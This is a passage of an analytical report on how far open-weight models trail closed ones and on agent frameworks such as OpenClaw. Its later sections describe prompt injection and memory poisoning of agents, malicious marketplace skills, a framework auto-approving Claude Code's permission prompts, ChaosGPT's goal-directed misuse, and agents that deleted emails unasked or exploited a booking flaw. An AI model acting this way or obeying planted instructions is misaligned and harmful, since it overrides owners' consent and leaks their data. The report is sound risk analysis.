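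CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private coding benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, models have to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, and GLM-5.2 scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference between the two gaps, since rewriting a program is also a bigger job than repairing one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would imply a lag of two months at most, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

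*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) describes an earlier case of this effect on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after OpenAI previewed o1, no open model had matched it on those problems. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 fell short too, though it was less than a point behind o1 on Epoch's general index.

Private tests can exaggerate the gap too. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

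Whether the lag appears to be shrinking depends on the choice of index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fits a straight line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index, and the line reaches zero on December 3. It then repeats the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and finds that their average lag had stayed at just under five months. As of December 3, Raschka's figure for the lag was three months.

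The closed models just above GLM-5.3 on Epoch's hacking index date from April. That puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind if the gap is measured to August, when Z.ai announced it, or about six months if measured to October, when Epoch published its estimate. For a developer's control, the date that matters is when the weights are published, which can be later than the announcement. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

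A lag in months measures how long open models took to match earlier closed models, not how far behind they are now. GLM-5.2 matched February's Opus 4.6 on hacking within about four months, but by then the leading closed models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the credit on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. AISI warned that its lag figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict how long open models would take to repeat those jumps.

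**Unreleased models.** Every estimate in the table measures the lag from when a closed model appears in public or when outsiders obtain a score for it. Developers have their models earlier than that, and Epoch notes that they sometimes withhold the most capable ones. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release and an open model matches it four months after release, the developer has had a seven-month lead, but public benchmarks would show a lead of only four months.

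### What the models cost to run

An attacker with a limited budget may prefer a model that trails the frontier if it costs much less. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI also compared the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These comparisons favour the cheaper models because they exclude tasks where a cheaper model fails and the user has to pay for another attempt.

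Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Even if the whole bill had risen 4.6-fold, a run on The Last Ones would have cost about $5.50. Mozilla also reports that on September 1 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index, at 60% of the price.

Advertised prices matter less to people who run the weights themselves, because they pay for hardware instead. Cheaper hardware means a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server was 10 index points below the overall leader, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match the closed leaders within a year. A lag of four months therefore applies to someone who can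 rent or buy a powerful server, but the lag may be closer to a year for a hobbyist with a gaming computer.

### The lag on long autonomous tasks

For a strategy that restrains power, open models' lag behind closed ones matters most on long tasks that a model carries out alone, because letting a model run unattended adds little to what it can do if it can't stay on task for more than twenty minutes.

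METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. From METR's data, Mozilla calculated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of tasks closed models could complete had been doubling every 5.5 months, so the leading closed models could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. The limit for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which would put the best open model of the time at about 7 hours. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and a trend line is a poor guide to how any particular model performs.

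A lag of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. If open models trail by 7 months, closed models can complete tasks 2.8 times as long at the newer rate, compared with 1.8 times at the older one.

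Results from The Last Ones suggest a longer lag than Mozilla's do. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but almost seven behind on the simulated networks, and Kimi K3 completed 11 or 12 fewer steps on average than the leading American models. Long tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. If a model completes each of 32 steps 98% of the time and cannot recover from a failure, it finishes about 52% of its attempts. At 93% per step, it finishes about 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest difference in reliability per step could produce a large difference in how often a model finishes the whole task.

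An agent on a long job also has to keep track of a long history. In one test that Mozilla cites, models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

Open models also do less well on office work. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and drafting short reports. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and one attempt without human help. No model reliably met Epoch's standard. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open models struggled even with those.

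Large software projects are an exception. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software engineering, scoring 78% to Claude Fable 5's 88%. GLM-5.3 ran inside Claude Code, the agent software Anthropic makes for its own models. A user who wants to run an open model unattended can thus use a closed developer's scaffold.

The best single estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on long hacking tasks in 2026 is probably six or seven months, though it rests on a handful of simulated networks and an index made up mostly of exploit-building tests. The evidence on long tasks in general is too mixed to support one number.

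A model half a year behind can also still be good enough to do harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, October 2026) reports an experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Working on its own, GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded against six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

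## Forecasts of whether the delay will last

According to estimates from 2026, a developer that restricts its best model has between two and ten months before outsiders have a comparable one. Whether the delay will be as long for its next model depends on how capabilities spread from closed models to open ones. Another developer can train a similar model independently, train one on the closed model's outputs, or learn the methods from researchers who publish or change jobs. The owner can also release the closed model's weights, or someone can steal or leak them.

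### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

In their model, an investment of i dollars buys a computing budget b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on hardware prices. That budget produces a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Putting these together,

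p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)).

Hardware and algorithms both improve, so f_c rises over time. This has an *access effect*, because a given level of performance costs less and more people can afford it. It also has a *performance effect*, because a given budget buys a better model.

Suppose a leading laboratory, an ordinary company and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the laboratory reaches a new capability first, then the company, and eventually the hobbyist. By then, the same efficiency gains have taken the laboratory well past that capability, so the spread of old capabilities is not evidence that anyone is catching up.

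Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for image classification every nine months. At those combined rates, the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's present level in about 22 months. This is a rough illustration, since language models may improve at a different rate.

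A tenfold disadvantage in computing is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Yet open models trail by far less than 22 months, which suggests that their developers use computing more efficiently or benefit from the leaders' work.

Budgets grow over time, and the leaders' have grown fastest, which widens the performance gap. Pilz and colleagues put the computing cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million and that of GPT-4 at up to $100 million. A performance ceiling narrows the gap. Once a model does a job about as well as anyone needs, the leader gains little from improving it, while others keep catching up. For example, if a model can already break into a badly defended company, a better one may not make that attack much worse. The leader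 could still use its stronger model, or more copies, for defence.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and tool use, the skills that make a model a good agent. Anthropic found that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected requests to it within 24 hours.

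Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, estimated in his newsletter Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The team behind Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion tokens of similar data. Lambert thought the data could meaningfully improve the later stages of the Chinese developers' training, but he doubted it was crucial to their models' abilities.

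*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which the benefit varied with the type of problem. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from commercial models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, whereas training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On harder mathematics problems, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions and 11% after training on final answers alone. Training on summaries of the commercial models' reasoning also helped, so showing customers only a summary makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

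Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computation a developer needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. In the calculation above, a fivefold saving would shrink the tenfold disadvantage to twofold and the delay from 22 months to about six and a half. That is close to the measured lags, but the match is weak evidence because all these inputs are rough.

Distillation also works less well for the newest skills. Developers now teach reasoning and tool use largely through reinforcement learning. Lambert pointed out that reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, so a follower still has to do much of the expensive training itself.

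Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers responded by pointing to a lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one illicit distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. This makes the accusation more plausible but doesn't show how much the distiller gained.

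The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described possible evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block Claude's answers about advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of that skill. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had not made hacking a priority.

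Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation while the best models are available through an API. Sequoia Capital, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. A developer could instead offer its best model only in its own products or to selected customers, which would also give it more control over tools and permissions. But Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will give up selling API access soon.

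### Researchers and their ideas

After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months, some using several times less training computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. In both cases the later teams had limited public information but knew that such a system could be built.

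Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing. Leading developers can also read open developers' papers and hire their researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for local prices. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, and they would have little reason to if they could copy what worked.

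Leading laboratories have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought such knowledge now spread mainly when employees changed companies. There is no good estimate of how many months a follower saves by gaining knowledge this way.

### Theft and leaks

Theft could eliminate the lag. A thief could even take a model before its developer releases it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. A thief gets the whole model and does not need to train anything, whereas a distiller gets only a model's answers.

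There is little public evidence about how well laboratories protect their weights. A thief would usually want to keep the theft secret, and the laboratory might not notice it, so a lack of reported thefts would not show that security was good.

Neither the theft nor the leak of a leading model can be predicted from trend lines, and how widely a copy spreads depends on who has it. A government that stole the model would probably keep it to itself, which would add one well-funded holder. An insider or an approved user who posted the weights online, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, would add thousands of holders.

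### Why developers publish, and the GLM-5.3 delay

Companies change their minds about publishing weights. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, that Meta then reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, and that it later said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and published its weights after DeepSeek succeeded with R1.

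Publishing a model's weights is a good way to win users from more expensive rivals. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), software executives said that leading closed models had become too expensive for everyday work, and that cheaper ones could do many routine tasks at as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

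A popular open-weight model may earn its developer little revenue, because other companies can host the weights and keep what customers pay. As training costs rise, developers have more reason to charge for their best models or keep them closed. Moonshot priced its own Kimi K3 service at roughly $12 per million tokens, which *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) compared to Anthropic's mid-priced models.

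Safety concerns can also delay the release of weights, as they did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the release of a companion model on August 27. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 itself on August 28, after missing its original date.

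Z.ai's own figures are the reason for the caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, more than twice its predecessor's score and well above Kimi K3's July score. Even if Anthropic's filters kept hacking skills from distillers, Z.ai still developed those skills by some route within weeks.

The Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that Z.ai used the delay for two more weeks of safety evaluation. The licence allows people to run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review, and only if they offer the model to others as a service. That condition applies to the largest cloud companies, which are also best able to compete with Z.ai's own service, but not to a small group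 that downloads the weights.

Selected security partners had early access to GLM-5.3, so the delay may have helped them repair some flaws. But the delay lasted two weeks, which is short compared with a lag of six or seven months, and Z.ai then released the model in full. Epoch's researchers reported their Firefox attacks two months later. Z.ai's conduct is evidence that an open developer will delay a release for safety reasons, but not that it will keep a dangerous model closed.

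### Who can run the published weights

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1,400 gigabytes. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 44 of them. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, or about seven cards. Many companies could buy a suitable server for GLM-5.3, but few hobbyists could.

Hobbyists can run smaller models, which have been improving too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag could be longer.

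Epoch AI has not published a newer estimate, and the other evidence from 2026 is mixed. An anonymous blog, Neoteric (2026), compared Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one graphics chip, with Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen scored 77.2% on a public set of software repair tasks and Claude scored 87.6%, a gap of about ten points, down from more than 25 a year earlier. On the broader index that Mozilla used, however, the best single-chip model was 23 points behind the leader. Consumer hardware may still be within a year of the frontier on popular coding tests, but whether this holds for long, unattended tasks is much less clear.

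The lag on consumer hardware could grow even if the largest open models kept pace, because the leaders' models are also getting bigger. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 73% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 80%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has ten trillion parameters. If so, a 27-billion-parameter model would be about 370 times smaller.

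People without suitable hardware can rent it. But Mantell and Stewart report that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so the price may limit how much renters use.

### Forecasts that the lag will persist

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese models would narrow much in the next two or three years. Most leading open models are Chinese, so the forecast roughly applies to open models too, provided that their developers keep publishing the weights. The forecast assumes that American export controls will continue to limit China's supply of advanced chips and that Chinese factories cannot quickly make up the difference. American companies are also building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

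Chinese developers could get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. The Chinese state could also pay for a much larger supply of computing, and Epoch AI saw signs of growing ambition in the latest five-year plan. But leading laboratories may increasingly use their own models to speed up research, which would widen the gap even if the difference in computing stayed the same.

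They can also keep their best models internal. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Distillers cannot copy an unreleased model, but its developer can use it to improve the next one.

In July 2026 scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed close to the frontier mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and that nobody would be talking about catching up if the public could see Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. But about two months after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Moonshot matched it on one general index with the open Kimi K3.1 Pro. That counts against the prediction, though scaling01 would probably object to the index.

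The forecast depends heavily on the index used. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's main index, but never on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, whereas agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index.

scaling01 also estimated how long the newest closed models would stay ahead. Kimi K3 matched a level that American models had reached about five months earlier. But on Epoch's index, the trend had Chinese models taking until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, 11 months after its announcement, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Using Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trends instead gave just under nine months. These dates depend on an estimated score for Mythos and on steady progress, but they answer the question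 a developer actually has, which is how long its newest model will stay unmatched. The answer is roughly twice as long as the usual lag figure suggests.

### Forecasts that the lag will shrink

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting with an important advance by a closed developer. They measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1 in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time has halved with each era, and that if it halved again, the next advance would stay exclusive to closed models for two or three months.

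The result rests on only three eras and depends on which models they compare. Their tests also show that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, another early model of the agent era. With that pair, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Their account also implies that the gap will reopen whenever a leader finds the next major advance, and the timing of that advance can't be predicted from a trend line.

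Simple extrapolation has already failed once. Dborin's trend line showed the delay shrinking to zero, but open models were still behind when the projected date arrived. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner than that. A developer planning for 2027 should probably not count on more than about nine months before an open model matches its newest one, and may have much less for any skill that open developers are deliberately training.

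## Field evidence from agent frameworks built on closed models

Anyone with an API key can attach tools to the newest closed model on the day it goes on sale, so outsiders can build powerful agents without waiting for open models to catch up. People have been doing this since 2023. Their agents show how much power users will give a model when its developer keeps the weights but lets users choose the tools.

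### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT, a free scaffold, appeared within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. It gave the model a goal, let it search the web and write code, and repeatedly prompted it for the next step. Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* attributes the excitement about Auto-GPT to GPT-4 being just good enough at multi-step reasoning to make such loops work. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned the US Senate that Auto-GPT might have "drastic and difficult to predict security consequences". But he later wrote in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once* that it "died a quick death, before it caused too much chaos".

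ChaosGPT, the agent whose anonymous developer told it to "destroy humanity", ran on the same kind of loop. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it collected information about nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win support, but it could not make long-term plans, hack computers or spread.

OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights, but outsiders were still able to let the model act autonomously and give it a goal of killing people. GPT-4 was not capable enough to do much with that autonomy or toward that goal. By the end of 2025, closed models had improved enough to make this kind of software useful, and far more people wanted it.

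### What OpenClaw connects and permits

OpenClaw is a free agent framework that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as a side project. It runs on the user's computer, and the user talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or iMessage. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the software into five parts. A gateway receives messages and sends each one to the right conversation. A runtime writes the prompt and runs the agent loop. Tools let the agent open files, control a browser and send messages. Skills are add-on files that explain how to do a particular job. Stored sessions record what happened earlier.

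A typical errand uses most of these parts. In Rudolph (2026), *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, the project's community manager imagines a user whose brother messages to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to deal with it, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and replies to the brother. This requires permission to read the user's email and send messages in the user's name.

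A framework's makers choose what its agent may do by default. *Exec approvals*, a page of OpenClaw's manual, describes one setting for which commands the agent may run on the user's machine and another for when a person must approve them. The defaults are "full" and "off", so the agent can run commands without asking. OpenClaw calls this "YOLO", short for "you only live once". Commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, are blocked by default, but the user has to set up the sandbox first.

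OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends the lack of prompts as "intentional UX" because one owner, or a team whose members trust each other, runs each installation and can decide what risks to take. But anyone who can message the agent shares its authority. If a user adds it to a busy Slack channel, others in the channel may be able to tell it what to do with the user's files.

By contrast, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks the user to approve each action by default. OpenClaw can run Claude through Claude Code and starts it with those normal permissions, but OpenClaw's own policy takes precedence when Claude Code requests permission. If the user has left that policy on "YOLO", OpenClaw automatically approves actions that Claude Code would otherwise have asked the user to approve.

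Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* explains that OpenClaw keeps its configuration, long-term memory and skills in local text files, which it can edit to improve itself. This makes the agent more useful over time, but it also lets an attacker leave instructions in those files. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives an example. An attacker plants a harmless-looking note in the agent's memory, telling it to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. A second note tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Weeks later the user asks for a financial report, and the agent sends the company's data to the attacker.

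Skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone using it can upload their own. The security company Koi had found 341 malicious skills there by February 1, 2026, and 824 by February 16. Some skills advertised as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers installed a program that steals data from Apple computers. Automatic scanning has not solved the problem. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study that ran three scanners on 67,453 submissions. Over 80% of the flagged skills were caught by just one of the three, and all three flagged only 0.69%.

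### How fast it spread

In January 2026, Anthropic complained that the original name, Clawdbot, sounded too much like Claude. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot and, three days later, OpenClaw. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, dates its sudden fame to the same month, when a post about it appeared on the technology forum Hacker News. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that it gained over 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week. By March 2 it had 247,000.

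Star counts measure interest, since a star is only a bookmark. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports a better measure of usage, an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running in early April. Tencent had also built a business product on top of OpenClaw.

Some of these agents have joined Moltbook, a forum where agents register their own accounts, post and comment. The Australian ADM+S Centre describes a post in which an agent reported that it could now wake its user's phone, open any app and scroll through TikTok, though the post does not prove that the agent did so. Agents on the forum also exchange tutorials and advice. An agent that reads these posts takes in text from strangers while holding its owner's passwords.

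Imitations of OpenClaw followed quickly. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 similar projects in about eight programming languages. Some run the agent in a sealed container for safety, while others are small enough for an old phone or a cheap microchip. The paper calls the whole class "insecure by default" because each program reads untrusted text, acts on its own, accepts extensions and has access to valuable things. It adds that a model's capability can no longer be separated from the setting in which the model runs. A developer that tests only the model therefore learns little about what OpenClaw or any of the 30 similar projects will do with it.

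The default settings matter more because so many people start with them. One choice by OpenClaw's developers set the initial permissions on perhaps a hundred thousand computers. Nobody has published how many owners tightened them.

### Security failures and official warnings

Several early failures were ordinary software flaws. Zheng and colleagues describe one in which an attacker only had to get the user to click a link. OpenClaw then sent the attacker its access token, a kind of password, which let the attacker run any program on the user's computer. In March 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the public internet, exposing their owners' API keys and other secrets. By late April a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities, including over 100 rated high and over 10 rated critical.

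A count like this partly reflects how many people were looking, but it does show that the framework was widely used long before anyone had made it safe. OpenClaw has since improved. *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and that the project fixed all those it could act on. Even so, *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that the August version included a new sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default.

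Fixing the code does not help when an agent misuses access that its owner meant it to have. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenClaw to organise old emails, only for the agent to decide that many had expired and delete them without checking. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw agent, asked to make a gym booking, exploited a security flaw in the gym's booking platform to manipulate the queue. Even a model that reliably refuses requests to hack things might not recognise that it has started hacking halfway through an errand.

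Attackers can also take over an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page or an email. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 attacks in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17%. In a different test, attacks that planted a lasting backdoor in the agent's files over several steps succeeded 95.5% of the time, and they usually worked even on models that resisted a single hidden instruction. According to the OpenClaw project, most of its failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

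Governments responded with warnings. China's national computer emergency centre issued an alert about OpenClaw, and a group of national agencies, including Australia's, published joint guidance that identified autonomous agent frameworks as a major route of attack. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw for financial transactions or in critical systems. It recommends a separate device and separate accounts for the agent, and human approval for any irreversible action. IMDA says the approval step should be built into the surrounding software, because a model may forget or bypass an instruction to get approval first.

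IMDA wrote this advice for the people who deploy the agent, which makes sense because they control the device and the accounts. But they also want the agent to have that access. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that extra access makes these systems more enjoyable to use and more dangerous (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*).

The record since January 2026 strongly supports the first step of the least-cautious-actor argument. Tens of thousands of people, and probably more, gave closed models wide access to their own computers within months of being able to. The record supports the later steps much less. The documented harm is mainly stolen credentials, lost data and exposed secrets, and the victims were usually the agents' owners. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary users with the models of early 2026. It is weak evidence of what a malicious user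 could do with a stronger model, and people who cause serious harm with an agent have good reason not to publicise it.

### Anthropic's count of a million tool calls

Most stories about OpenClaw are about things going wrong. A provider can also see the ordinary cases, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published attempt to count them. It uses two data sources from late 2025 and early 2026.

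The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. Claude read each call with its context, including the standing instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the agent had any safeguards, whether a person was involved, and whether the action was reversible. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

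About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can test the result and undo mistakes.

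These shares are reassuring about the typical call, but in a sample this large the exceptions are numerous. About 200,000 calls had no visible safeguard, 270,000 had no visible human involvement, and 8,000 were irreversible. People were also less involved in harder work. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

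The second source is Claude Code. Because this is Anthropic's own product, it can follow whole sessions and see how users supervise them. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

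Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible for a programmer who has the screen open, but less comforting for an agent that runs overnight, because nobody is there to interrupt it.

The rise from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much experience changes users' behavior. The analysis covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and more cautious people may have used it less or given up.

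Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The growth was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, most users were limiting the models' autonomy by choice, though some allowed a little more each month.

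### What single tool calls leave out

Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions. It can see that an agent read a file and that an agent sent a message, but it often can't tell whether the same agent did both as part of one plan. This is a serious problem for judging risk, because a harmful project can consist of steps that each look harmless.

It also makes the 0.8% figure hard to interpret. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that the session includes at least one irreversible action is 1 − 0.992^200, or about 80%. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so the true share of sessions would be lower. The published data are not enough to determine how much lower.

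The sample also counts calls rather than agents. A coding agent that edits a file 300 times has 300 chances to appear in it, while an agent that makes one bank transfer has one. The figures for safeguards and human involvement therefore mostly reflect agents that make many calls, and many of those agents write software.

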